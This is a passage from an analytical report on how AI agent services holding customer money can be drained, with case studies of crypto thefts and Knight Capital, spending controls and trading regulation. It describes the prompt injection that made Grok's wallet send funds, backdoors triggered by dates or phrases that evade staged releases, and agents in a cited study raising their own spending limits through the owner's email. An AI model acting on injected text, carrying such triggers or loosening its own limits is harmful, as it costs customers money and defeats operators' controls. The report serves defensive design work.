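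The theft also suggests how hard it is to protect a valuable signer. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance had detected and prevented 57 suspected attacks linked to North Korea during 2026. The FBI attributed the October theft to North Korea too, although the sister of the country's leader called the claim a provocation. If all these attacks were separate and equally serious, one in 58 succeeded. The service in the earlier example could tolerate only about one success in 100,000 attacks. The comparison is rough, since Binance did the counting and the figure is of interest only because one attack succeeded. But it doesn't support the hope that skilled staff make a central service thousands of times harder to rob.

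A smaller theft followed four days later. Mercado Bitcoin, Brazil's largest crypto exchange, stopped deposits and withdrawals on 2 November. *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* (2026), part of Web3 Is Going Just Great's running log of crypto failures, reports that an attacker had emptied the exchange's internet-connected wallets on at least ten blockchains in about 25 minutes. Researchers put the loss at about $49 million.

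### Separate keys, the same faulty code

Binance kept its customers' money in shared wallets, whereas owners of a Coldcard, a small device that stores Bitcoin keys offline, each held their own keys. Coldcard owners still lost money together. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*, traces the thefts to a 2021 software update that made the device create recovery phrases that followed a pattern, when they should have been random. Attackers who knew the pattern could generate likely phrases on their own computers and check which ones opened wallets containing money, without touching a device or deceiving its owner.

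On 30 July 2026, thieves emptied 1,196 addresses of about $70.2 million in 41 minutes. More thefts over the next four days brought the total to about $116 million from more than 5,200 addresses. The first 1,196 addresses held an average of more than $58,000 each. In a later wave, thieves took 208 bitcoin from 1,912 addresses, or about $7,000 each. The thieves may well have sorted the addresses by balance and emptied the richest first, which is easy because Bitcoin balances are public.

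About 40% of the losses came after the first 41 minutes, so a fast enough response might have saved some of the money. But the manufacturer, Coinkite, did not hold the keys, so it could only advise owners to move their money. Many of them had probably chosen the device because they could put it away and forget about it.

SecondFi, a wallet for the cryptocurrency ADA, did better after a similar failure in June. Each signature its software produced depended on a number that should have been secret. Under certain conditions, anybody could calculate that number from public transaction data and use it to work out the private key. PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallet SecondFi Shutters After $2.4 Million Theft* (2026) reports that thieves stole 16.1 million ADA, worth $2.4 million, from 374 addresses. SecondFi secured another 129 million ADA, about 89% of the threatened money, presumably by using the same flaw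 to work out the keys and move the money before the thieves could. In August it planned to open a portal where owners could recover their money.

Thieves stole a reported $953,000 from 48 wallets at Bloom, a crypto-trading bot, in 94 seconds. Few operators could read an alert, decide it was real and shut down a service in that time.

An agent service might be vulnerable because it keeps all its customers' keys in one place, as Binance did, or because the same faulty software created each customer's separate key.

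### A trading error with no thief

Knight Capital, then one of the largest share traders in the United States, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders. The new orders accidentally activated an old, unused function on the eighth server. That function kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had been filled. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

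Knight's staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to make the same mistake as the eighth. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

Knight traded for itself, so the losses did not come out of customers' accounts, but the case is a useful comparison for services like Robinhood's, where an agent can trade but cannot send cash to a stranger. Knight lost money without any theft, by buying and selling huge numbers of shares at bad prices in trades that it mostly could not cancel. An agent service with a faulty update could lose its customers' money in the same way. Like the Grok theft, the case also shows how easily a mistake in installing software can bring back an old danger.

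### How fast the money went

The table compares the cases. A dash means the detail is not known. The loss per minute is the total loss divided by the duration, except for Binance, where it covers the 20 minutes in which most of the money moved out.

| Case | Shared component | Accounts | Loss | Duration | Loss per minute | What stopped it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet at Bankr, May 2026 | Bot that acted on Grok's posts | 1 wallet | about $200,000 | – | – | – | 80% came back; rest undecided |
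| Bankr, 19 May 2026 | Disputed | 14 wallets | probably $170,000–$440,000 | – | – | Bankr halted transactions | Bankr promised refunds |
| aixbt, March 2025 | Dashboard, according to the team | 1 wallet | about $100,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Bloom | – | 48 wallets | $953,000 | 94 seconds | about $608,000 | – | – |
| Coldcard, first wave, July 2026 | Code that created recovery phrases | 1,196 addresses | $70.2 million | 41 minutes | $1.7 million | Nothing central; owners had to move their money | Apparently the owners |
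| SecondFi, June 2026 | Code that signed transactions | 374 addresses | $2.4 million | – | – | The company secured the remaining money | – |
| Binance, October 2026 | Signing service | Pooled company wallets | $6.34 billion | most within 20 minutes; last transfer after almost 4 hours | about $300 million | Removal of the lasting permission | Binance |
| Mercado Bitcoin, November 2026 | – | Pooled company wallets | about $49 million | 25 minutes | up to $2 million | – | The exchange |
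| Knight Capital, 2012 | Software that sent orders | The firm's own account | over $460 million | 45 minutes | $10 million | Staff shut the software down | Knight and its shareholders |

The speeds in the table are approximate. The Korea Times' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) reports that most of the Binance theft took about 20 minutes, but averaging the whole loss over almost four hours would give only $27 million a minute. The National puts the start of the theft about 20 minutes later than Binance does, perhaps because it relied on Ethereum blockchain records and the thieves took XRP first. The estimate for Mercado Bitcoin may include money from a second wave of thefts, which would make its listed speed too high.

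The number of accounts emptied per minute varied much less than the amount of money taken per minute. The thieves emptied about 31 wallets a minute at Bloom and 29 addresses a minute in the first Coldcard wave. At 30 accounts a minute, a thief would need more than two days to drain the 100,000 accounts in the earlier example, stealing about $60,000 a minute. An operator who stopped the theft after an hour would lose $3.6 million, less than 2% of the $200 million total. If the same money were in a few pooled wallets and were stolen as fast as Binance's was, it would be gone in about 40 seconds.

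Relying on that difference would be unwise, because two thefts with similar speeds don't establish a limit, and both sets of thieves may have had no reason to go faster. A single Bitcoin transaction can collect money from many addresses, and a thief can prepare thousands of transactions in advance. If one text hijacked 43,000 agents, as in the earlier calculation, each agent could also send its own payment at the same time. Separate accounts might therefore slow down a thief who has to sign for each one, but do little to slow an attack in which the service signs for everybody at once.

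These thefts took much less time than the preparation for them, so an operator has far more time to prevent one than to interrupt it. The Binance attackers spent more than four months reaching the signing service, and the Coldcard flaw was five years old. Bankr had earlier blocked Grok, which shows that the company knew of the problem long before it lost money.

### Getting money back, and who paid

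Binance recovered a good part of its loss because some of the stolen coins were dollar tokens, which their issuers can freeze. Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar token, froze nearly $1.57 billion, and Circle froze more than $800 million. Together with other partners, they froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The thieves could still spend the coins that have no issuer. Bitcoin also has no issuer, so nobody could freeze the money from the Coldcard wallets in the same way. An agent service that held mostly dollar tokens could therefore hope to recover more after a theft than one that held bitcoin.

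Binance promised to cover the whole loss. This was more than six times the $1 billion fund it keeps for security breaches, so most of the money had to come from the company. By 31 October it had replaced 98% of the missing assets. The Block's *Binance* (2026), which is generally favourable to the company, puts the loss at about 4.4% of Binance's reserves and calls this the smallest share lost in any exchange theft for which an estimate is possible. WazirX lost close to half of its reserves in an earlier theft, and Mt. Gox lost most of its bitcoin and closed.

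The size of a loss is a poor guide to whether customers get their money back. Binance was rich enough to cover the largest crypto theft. Knight lost less than a tenth as much, but survived only because other companies put in $400 million within days. A rival took it over the next year. Bankr promised to refund everybody, but had only 14 wallets to cover.

Full refunds also don't undo all the harm. Binance stopped all customers from withdrawing money for about three days while crypto prices fell. Bitget, another exchange, took about eight days to restore withdrawals of every asset after a security incident in September. In the first nine and a half hours after Binance began to reopen, customers withdrew $4.65 billion and deposited about $1 billion. A weaker company might have survived the theft and then failed because too many customers wanted their money back at the same time.

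SecondFi's users also lost their wallet provider, because the company decided to close both SecondFi and its sister wallet, Yoroi. There is no sign that anyone has reimbursed the Coldcard owners. They controlled their own keys, so no exchange or custodian owed them the money, and the manufacturer had never held it.

### What nobody notices

These cases are a biased sample, because people noticed them when the losses were large, sudden or odd enough to report. Blockchain records also made most of the thefts visible to outsiders, while a broker could lose money in a similar way and describe it only in a private letter to customers. A compromised agent that overpaid by a few dollars on each trade might never appear in this list. Attacks that a service stopped before any money left are mostly missing too.

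The size of a typical theft can therefore be misleading. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted 207 attacks in a six-month period of 2026, with losses of about $972 million in total, or $4.7 million on average. The Binance theft was more than six times that total, and The National estimates that it was more than double all the other hacks of the year so far combined. A forecast of a bad month for the industry based on the first half of 2026 would have been far too low, which fits the earlier calculation for shared failures.

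The record of thefts from agent services is far too small to estimate how often these services fail. It contains three thefts, of which two were from the same company and two have disputed causes. Nobody publishes how many services and accounts went through the same period without a loss, so there is no total from which to calculate a rate. The small sums stolen don't show that agent services are safe, because until recently these services held little money.

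The Grok theft shows that a prompt injection can make a real service send away a large sum, at least from a wallet with wide permissions and no spending limit that prevented it. The larger cases show that a signer, a piece of wallet code or an order system can expose many people's money within minutes. No publicly documented case combines the two, with a corrupted model draining thousands of customers' accounts.

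None of these cases involved poisoned model weights, as far as anyone knows. Matsuoka's search for such an attack, which ended in August, found no complete example either. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since an investigator could easily mistake a hidden trigger for a prompt injection, and companies such as Bankr often leave the cause of a theft unexplained. Thieves also may not have needed poisoning so far. CertiK, a security firm, attributes the largest breaches of 2026 to stolen credentials and compromised devices, and the attackers at Binance got in with a fake job offer.

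## Limits, delays and emergency stops

A theft as fast as the one at Bloom is over before staff can respond, so an operator has to set a limit in advance on how much money can leave and have software enforce it.

A policy engine runs on the service's servers, outside the model, and uses fixed rules to allow or refuse each transaction before the signer signs it. A smart contract that holds the customer's money can apply similar rules on the blockchain, where they still work if an attacker takes over the service's servers.

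| Control | What it refuses or delays | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap | Any single payment above a set amount | Policy engine or smart contract |
| Daily cap | Any payment that takes an account's total for the day above a set amount | Policy engine or smart contract, with a running total for each account |
| Expiring permission | Anything the agent orders after the permission ends | Signer or smart contract |
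| Approved-recipient list | Payments to any address not on the list | Policy engine or smart contract |
| Waiting period | Large transfers and first transfers to a new recipient, for a set time | Withdrawal queue or smart contract |
| Fleet-wide limit | Any payment that takes the total for all accounts above a set amount | A counter that every signer consults |
| Automatic halt | All payments, once a chosen alarm goes off | Signer or order system |

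One customer's smart contract cannot easily track outflows from other customers' accounts. A limit on total outflows across all customers therefore usually needs a central counter, which is another shared component that an attacker might corrupt.

### How much can still leave

A per-transaction cap does little by itself. With a cap of $100, a thief needs 20 payments to empty a $2,000 account, and software can send those in seconds. With a daily cap of $100, emptying the account takes about 20 days. But if all 100,000 accounts in the example pay at once, $10 million can still leave on the first day, possibly within minutes. If the cap resets at midnight, a thief who starts just before then can take another $10 million just after. Applying the cap to the previous 24 hours prevents this.

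In *Autonomous AI Agents With Wallet Access*, a forum discussion among developers, one contributor argues that spending limits make a hijacked agent "a $50/day problem, not a $5 million problem". This is true of a single wallet, but if 100,000 wallets share the same fault, a limit of $50 a day on each still allows total losses of $5 million a day.

If N accounts each hold v and have a daily cap of c, a theft that continues for D days can take at most N × min(v, cD). Doubling the number of accounts therefore doubles the possible loss, even if the caps stay the same.

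A fleet-wide limit has no N in it. If at most L may leave in any period of length w, and the operator stops everything after a time T, the loss is at most L × T/w, with T/w rounded up to a whole number. A limit of $500,000 an hour with a halt after two hours therefore allows about $1 million. (If the counter resets on the hour, a theft lasting two hours can fall across three clock hours and take $1.5 million.)

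The daily cap is still useful because it spreads the loss across more customers. No customer loses more than $100 that day, so a thief has to take money from at least 10,000 customers to reach $1 million. Without the cap, the $1 million could be everything that 500 customers own. A reserve of $1 million, or $10 per customer, would cover the loss in either case, but a service with no fleet-wide limit needs a reserve of close to $200 million.

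These bounds hold only if the counter covers every way that money can leave, including lasting permissions like the one the Binance thieves obtained, and values each asset correctly. The thief must also be unable to change the limit, and the halt has to happen on time. If nobody responds from Friday evening until Monday morning, about 60 hours, a thief can take $30 million under the same limit.

The halt could be automatic. Suppose the software stops all payments when the hourly total reaches the limit two hours in a row. A thief who knows this can keep the total just below the limit, at $490,000 an hour, and take nearly $12 million a day, less whatever honest customers withdraw. An alarm set at a lower total would catch this thief but would go off more often on busy days.

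Expiring permissions reduce the number of accounts an attacker can reach at once. If each customer lets the agent act for one hour a day, and these hours are spread evenly, about 4,200 accounts holding $8.3 million are open at any moment. This helps against a sudden attack, but a corrupted model that nobody notices for a whole day can still take money from every account during that account's permitted hour.

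Waiting periods work unusually well against an attack on many accounts. Suppose large transfers wait 24 hours while the customer receives a notice, and only 1% of customers read it in time. A thief who robs one customer will almost always succeed, but if customers notice independently, a thief who tries to rob 500 at once has less than a 1% chance that none of them complains. One complaint is enough for the operator to stop all 500 transfers, though someone still has to act on it. Knight Capital's staff failed to act on the warning emails they received.

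Notifications sent after the event give no such protection. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, Robinhood sends a notification for every trade and lets customers disconnect an agent at any time, but the company warns that AI-driven trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

### Ways around a limit

A cap offers no protection if a hijacked agent can change it. ESMA, the European Union's financial markets regulator, distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks in its guidance for trading firms, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A soft block warns the trader, who can proceed anyway. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot lift it without a review that includes the firm's risk and compliance staff. A cap that an agent can raise through its normal connection is at best a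 soft block.

Human traders get around limits too. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, summarizes its examination findings in *Market Access Rule*. Some firms changed credit limits during the day without requiring approval, and some didn't make sure that temporary increases ended. An agent service could reduce this danger by delaying every increase by a day and applying reductions immediately. The delay would also help when a hijacked agent persuades its user to raise the limit.

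A thief can also divide one large payment into many small ones. Trading firms legitimately split big orders into "child orders" to get a better price, and ESMA says they must check the running total against the original order as well as checking each child order. FINRA found a similar gap at brokers that relied on separate control systems and never added up one customer's activity across them. An agent service would have this problem if it counted card payments, share orders and crypto transfers separately.

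Bad trades are harder to stop because the money goes to an approved recipient. Suppose a thief creates a worthless token and offers it on an approved exchange. The hijacked agents buy it, the thief collects their dollars, and a counter that values the token at its purchase price records no loss. Restricting agents to widely traded assets blocks the simplest version of this attack. According to Finder's *What happens to your money*, customers of Coinbase for Agents can restrict which assets their agent trades, how much capital it has and how large each trade can be.

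For widely traded assets, a service can add a price collar, which refuses any trade priced too far from the market. With a 1% collar, each trade can lose up to 1% of its value. If each account may trade its full balance once a day, the fleet can lose $2 million a day. Without a limit on the number of trades, an account can lose half its value in 69 full-balance trades. A price collar therefore needs both a limit on trading volume and a market price that the thief cannot influence.

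### Theft that stays below the limits

A patient thief who took 0.1% of the $200 million each day would get $200,000 a day and $6 million in 30 days, six times as much as the fast thief gets before the halt. Each customer would lose $2 a day, far below the $100 cap, and the fleet-wide limit would allow 60 times the $200,000 total.

According to the forum discussion, an agent that loses 0.1% on each trade because of slightly corrupted data would drain a wallet within weeks. The speed of the loss depends on how often the agent trades. Losing half the balance takes almost two years at one trade a day and a week at 100 trades a day.

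Customers are unlikely to notice a loss hidden in slightly poor prices. A 3% move in a crypto price changes a $2,000 balance by $60, so a missing $2 is easy to overlook. The operator can see much more by comparing each trade with an independent market price at the same moment. If honest trades miss that price by about 0.3%, randomly in either direction, the differences would average out to about 0.001% over 100,000 trades, and a steady loss of 0.1% would be obvious within a day.

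The operator could then set a limit on the losses themselves. If all trading stopped once the unexplained shortfall reached 0.2% of assets, the slow thief would get about $400,000. This works only if someone has chosen the right comparison in advance. For example, a check of trading prices would not detect losses disguised as subscription fees.

### What limits cost honest customers

Mao and colleagues point out that a loose spending policy lets large unauthorised transactions through, while a tight one interferes with legitimate work. If one customer in 200 wants to spend over $100 on a given day, the daily cap stops 500 honest payments. The service could let customers approve these individually, but approval takes time. One contributor to the forum discussion objects that an agent that needs human approval for every trade above $1,000 would miss the best opportunities, because they don't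 last long.

The fleet-wide limit costs customers most in a falling market. Suppose a fifth of them want to withdraw everything at once. At $500,000 an hour, paying out their $40 million would take more than three days. If prices fell steadily by 10% over that time, these customers would lose about $2 million, twice what a thief could take under the limit.

Two exemptions would remove much of this burden. Customers could sell without limit into a dollar token inside their accounts, since the sale takes no money out of the service. A price collar would block sales too far from the market price. Customers could also withdraw without limit to an address they had registered weeks earlier, since a thief gains nothing by sending customers their own money. The operator would have to protect the registered addresses, because anyone who could change them could bypass the limit.

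A complete halt meant to protect customers can also lose them money, because a stopped agent can't sell a falling asset or add collateral to a loan. The European Commission's technical standard for automated trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind.

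An attacker might also cause a halt on purpose. If the fleet-wide counter includes every withdrawal, a customer with $500,000 could deposit it, withdraw it, and use up the hour's limit for everyone else for a few fees. This might be worthwhile to someone who had bet on a falling price or wanted to extort money from the operator. With a daily cap of $100 per account, the attacker would need 5,000 accounts. This danger is still hypothetical for agent services, but it gives operators another reason to let customers withdraw to their own registered addresses during a halt. Frequent false alarms would also tempt the operator to raise the threshold, which would help a later thief.

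### Releasing a model update in stages

In a staged release, the operator first gives a model update to a small canary group and leaves everyone else on the old version. If 1,000 accounts receive it first, an immediate theft from all of them costs at most $2 million instead of $200 million.

The EU standard similarly requires trading firms to set limits before deploying an algorithm. These limits cover the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes and the number of markets it uses. The preamble adds that the limits should be cautious and that the firm should watch the algorithm more closely than usual.

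A larger group is more likely to reveal rare faults. One thousand accounts over a week give 7,000 account-days. A fault that affects one account in 1,000 each day will almost certainly appear in that time. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only about a 7% chance of appearing, although it would affect roughly one customer a day after release to all 100,000 customers. If no fault appears during the week, the operator can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.043% a day, but a rate that low could still affect up to 43 customers a day after full release.

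A canary group may also catch a backdoor that activates by accident. At the 0.06% rate mentioned earlier, a group making 7,000 requests would see about four unexplained actions. Other backdoors may activate by accident less often, so a week without unexplained actions doesn't show that the model has no backdoor.

This arithmetic does not apply if the backdoor is triggered by a future date or by a phrase that the attacker has not yet published, because the fault rate during the test is then zero, whatever the size of the group. The attacker can wait until the release is complete. The operator could run some test agents with the clock set forward, which might reveal a date trigger. The operator could also show each headline to the canary accounts a few minutes early, so that a trigger phrase in the news would affect them first. But the other accounts would then trade on slightly old news, and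 this delay would not catch a trigger hidden in a customer's own message.

Staging also requires the operator to know when the model has changed. An outside vendor might alter a hosted model without changing its name, and all accounts would then get the new version at once. ESMA says a firm should consider new tests after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

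### What the law requires of automated traders

Brokers have had to build many of these controls for years. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that reject any order exceeding a preset credit or capital threshold, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

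The rule was already in the Code when Knight Capital made its losses, so a legal duty to have limits doesn't guarantee that the limits work.

The EU standard is more detailed. It requires price collars, maximum order sizes and a throttle on repeated executions. The throttle disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. Monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of an unusual event. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A firm that lets clients send orders through its own connection must apply its own checks to those orders, and only the firm may change the settings for those checks.

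Both rules contain a version of the fleet-wide limit, since they apply to the firm's total exposure as well as each customer's. But they are mainly meant to protect the broker and the market. A customer who spends $2,000 of their own money on a bad share does not threaten the broker's finances, so a threshold that satisfies the American rule could be far too high to protect customers from a hijacked agent. The kill function can cancel unexecuted orders, but it cannot reverse a completed trade or a settled blockchain transfer.

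FINRA says the American rule generally applies to securities traded on exchanges and similar systems. It would not normally cover a service that only swaps ether for a dollar token.

### Whether these duties extend to AI agents

No American or European rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to require limits or kill switches specifically for AI agents that trade or pay for consumers, but existing rules apply to some of these agents. ESMA defines an algorithm as computerised instructions that determine at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. An AI agent that decides what to buy and when seems to qualify, and ESMA says that human approval of each order doesn't change this.

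ESMA also says that when one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible for complying with the trading standard. *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026) reports that the German broker Scalable Capital has opened its platform to major AI assistants for analysing portfolios and initiating trades. ESMA does not discuss whether a private customer using a chatbot counts as a market participant. Its briefing is not binding, and ESMA acknowledges that neither the trading standard nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI. The EU's AI Act does not treat AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year.

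American regulators have so far relied on existing rules. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's guidance for 2026, says FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. It warns that AI agents may act beyond a user's intended authority, but says only that firms "may wish to consider" guardrails. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that FINRA was still asking brokers how they were approaching agentic AI.

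In June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agentic trading, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* describes the letter as a request for information, with a reply due by 31 July. In the meantime, the platforms choose their own protections. Those that Finder lists for Robinhood, Public, SoFi and Coinbase, such as separate accounts, customer approval and trade-size caps, all protect one customer at a time. Finder lists no fleet-wide limits, though a platform might have one that it doesn't advertise.

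India has gone furthest, with a framework for private investors who use automated trading. Its market regulator made the framework fully applicable from 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025). Under the circular reproduced by Tax Management India, software providers act as the broker's agents, and orders sent through them must carry an identifier from the exchange. The National Stock Exchange treats every order that a client's software sends through a broker's interface as algorithmic (NSE, 2025), so an AI agent's orders should count too, however the agent works. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if they exceed the exchange's threshold of 10 orders per second. If the exchange counts each client separately, 100,000 hijacked agents could each send one order in the same second without any of them crossing that threshold.

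American payments law mainly decides who bears a loss afterwards. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that a customer who reports an unauthorised payment in time is typically liable for at most $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. It is less clear how a merchant can prove that a customer authorised a payment made by an AI agent. If connecting the agent counts as authorisation, the customer could lose this protection even when the agent has followed a thief's instructions.

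## Keeping keys, rules and users apart from the model

A hijacked agent must not be able to change its spending limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several American universities, argues more generally that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Software outside the model should check every action before it happens, and the model should have no way to alter or avoid that check.

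The principle applies whether the harmful request comes from an injected instruction, a backdoor in the weights or an ordinary mistake. An operator therefore wouldn't need to find a backdoor to contain it, which is useful because detectors are so unreliable. But the security then depends entirely on the other software, which for an agent service means the policy engine, the signer and the servers they run on. An attacker who takes over any of these can still do great damage.

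### Three mechanisms

The first of the three mechanisms the paper recommends is a strict separation of instructions from data. Databases already have this separation, because a programmer fixes the command in advance and whatever a visitor types can only fill in the blanks. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the web pages it reads as a single stream of text. Developers can mark the outside text and train the model to respect the marks, but attackers have repeatedly got around these defenses, and the paper conjectures that persistent attackers always will. Even perfect separation would not prevent harm from false data. An agent that reads a false price may overpay even if it follows only its owner's instructions.

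Another mechanism, least privilege, gives the agent only the permissions its current task needs. A phone app can declare its permissions once because it does a fixed job, but an agent's job changes with every request. If a customer types "pay my electricity bill", the system has to turn that into a precise rule, such as one payment to the electricity company for no more than the amount billed. It also has to confirm that the rule matches what the customer meant. Existing systems typically have a language model write the rule and don't check the result.

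Information flow control labels each piece of data with its source and restricts what may be done with it. A service could let an agent read web pages but refuse to pay any address that came from them. But a model mixes everything it reads, so for now its output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. The rule might therefore block every payment by an agent that has read one untrusted page.

The paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents, most of which leaked data, and argues that these mechanisms could have prevented many of them. It doesn't build or test a system, and it treats all three mechanisms as open research problems. For now, agent services have cruder options. They can keep the key and the rules away from the model, and keep each user's session away from other users' accounts.

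### Keeping the key from the model

A trusted execution environment, a sealed compartment on a server, holds the private key where the model cannot read it. Threshold signing splits the key into shares on several machines, and a set number of them must cooperate to produce a signature. They never assemble the whole key, so a thief who breaks into one machine should learn nothing useful.

Both methods protect the key, but not necessarily the money. If an injected instruction causes an agent to request a payment to a thief, the sealed compartment correctly confirms that the request came from the agent and signs it. Machines holding key shares would do the same. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for agents, acknowledges that isolation cannot directly establish whether a request still reflects what the user wanted.

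*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, describes a stricter form of threshold signing. Each machine runs its own copy of the agent, and the machines sign only if the copies agree. This would stop a thief who controls one server, but identical copies that read the same malicious text may well agree on the same bad payment. The proposal also discusses having the server prove mathematically that the right agent code produced each transaction. A transaction caused by an injected instruction would still pass that test, because the injection changes what the agent reads, not its code.

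Some products let customers undo the separation. MetaMask offers a mode in which customers supply their own recovery phrase and keep the key on their own computer. A hijacked agent with enough access to that computer could presumably read the key.

Requiring several signers can also fail in simpler ways. Halborn's review of the largest crypto thefts of May 2026 includes StablR, which had three keys to the contract that issues its tokens but required only one to sign. A thief with one key locked out the holders of the other two and stole about $2.8 million. At another crypto project, SUPERFORTUNE AI, an attacker changed the destination of a transfer while a wallet with several signers was executing it, and received tokens worth about $15 million.

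### How THORChain lost a split key

THORChain is a network for swapping cryptocurrencies between blockchains. Independent operators run its nodes, and groups of nodes hold shares of the keys to its five vaults. On 15 May 2026, a thief emptied one vault of about $10.7 million. According to THORChain's first report, the thief had joined as a new operator two days earlier, after posting a deposit of about 635,000 of the network's tokens.

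To sign together, the nodes do arithmetic on each other's encrypted numbers. Each node supplies an encryption key, which it should make by multiplying two large secret prime numbers. According to THORChain's technical report, the thief multiplied many smaller primes instead, and the other nodes could not detect the difference. The thief then made 864 signing attempts fail over two and a half days. Each failure looked like a routine fault but leaked a fragment of another node's share. With enough fragments, the thief reconstructed the whole key and could sign alone.

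zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* blames a flawed implementation and warns that this can happen even when the underlying method is sound. The attack combined three flaws in a software library that THORChain had taken from Binance. Binance had fixed two of them in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain was still running an older version. Its team had judged each flaw minor. The only one that researchers had publicly described gave an attacker about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning anything in a signing session, whereas the three together made the leak certain. THORChain calls the combination a previously unknown attack, and that seems fair, but an up-to-date library would still have prevented it.

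THORChain also had a rule much like those of a policy engine. Before signing, each node simulates the transaction and refuses if it would leave the vault short. The thief already had the key and never asked the nodes to sign, so the attack bypassed this check, as Rekt News' *THORChain* notes. A second check, which compares expected balances with actual ones, halted the network automatically, but only after the money had gone. Blockworks reports a pause within eight minutes, while THORChain gives about 52 minutes for six blockchains, perhaps because it counts until the last of them stopped.

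Splitting the key had failed to prevent the theft, but dividing the money among five vaults limited the loss to one vault. The other four had separate keys, and the thief's node belonged to only one group. Robbing a second vault would have required another node and another deposit worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

An agent service that splits keys among its own servers would not let a stranger join, so this attack would first require breaking into one of them. But threshold signing is meant to keep keys safe even after a break-in at one server, and at THORChain one dishonest participant was enough to defeat it. A service could at least watch for a single node causing far more than its share of failed signatures, a warning that THORChain missed.

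### Rules the model cannot change

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) presents a design in which the policy engine records its decision on each proposed transaction. The signer verifies that record before signing, so the agent cannot skip the engine. The survey describes a joint failure of agent, policy engine and signer as the most dangerous kind. This could happen if the three share credentials or run in the same environment, as they might at a small company.

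An agent can also change its own rules if it has access to the channel customers use to approve changes. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested Circle's agent wallets in *I-HITL* and found that agents with access to their owner's email often raised their own spending limits, because the passcode for approving a change was sent there.

Rules can also interact in ways that customers don't expect. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, the engine approves an action if any one of the agent's policies permits it. If a customer sets a $100 limit but forgets an older rule allowing $5,000, the effective limit is still $5,000. The protocol therefore requires a human to authorise any change that gives an agent more freedom.

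*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that rules on the blockchain are easier to enforce but can be rigid, expensive and too public for some institutions. Wherever the rules run, deciding whether an approved recipient is the right one takes judgement that fixed rules don't provide. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, excludes poor decisions that comply with the policy from its security guarantee, so it wouldn't protect a customer whose agent spends $2,000 on a terrible but permitted token.

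### Checking a transaction again as it runs

A check made before signing can be out of date by the time the transaction runs, because an attacker may have traded ahead of the transaction to move the price or altered a contract it uses. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this state drift. The paper's guard checks each transaction before signing it and attaches conditions that the customer's wallet enforces during execution.

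Suppose an agent wants to swap $2,000 of USDC for ether. The guard first tries the swap on a private copy of the blockchain and records what changes, such as the arrival of ether worth $1,990. The guard would refuse immediately if the swap sent money to a personal address the owner hadn't approved, left an untrusted contract with permission to spend from the wallet, or took away the wallet's ownership of a contract.

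The solver runs next. It is a program that either finds numbers satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist. Ghosh's tests limited losses to $25 plus 3% of the value leaving the wallet for each transaction, which is $85 for this swap, and to $5,000 for a whole session. The solver looks for prices within 0.5% of the current ones at which the swap would break these rules. If it finds any, the guard refuses the swap and gives the agent those prices as the reason.

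The guard then sets conditions for the real swap. No more than 2,000 USDC may leave, no other tracked asset may decrease, and at least 99% of the expected ether (about $1,970 worth) must arrive. The guard signs only if the solver proves that every outcome meeting these conditions also obeys the policy. The worst such outcome loses about $50, so the guard signs. If the proof had failed, the guard would have tried again with 100% of the expected ether, and refused to sign if that failed too.

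The wallet is a smart contract that runs the swap and checks the conditions in one indivisible step. If an attacker has moved the price so that the customer would receive only $1,800 worth of ether, the contract cancels the swap and the customer loses only the network fee.

Ghosh compared the guard with simpler defences on 140 harmful and 120 honest scripted scenarios. The approved list named the contracts, functions and recipients that the agent could use.

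| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios allowed | Total taken by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Approved list | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and solver only | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Full guard | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

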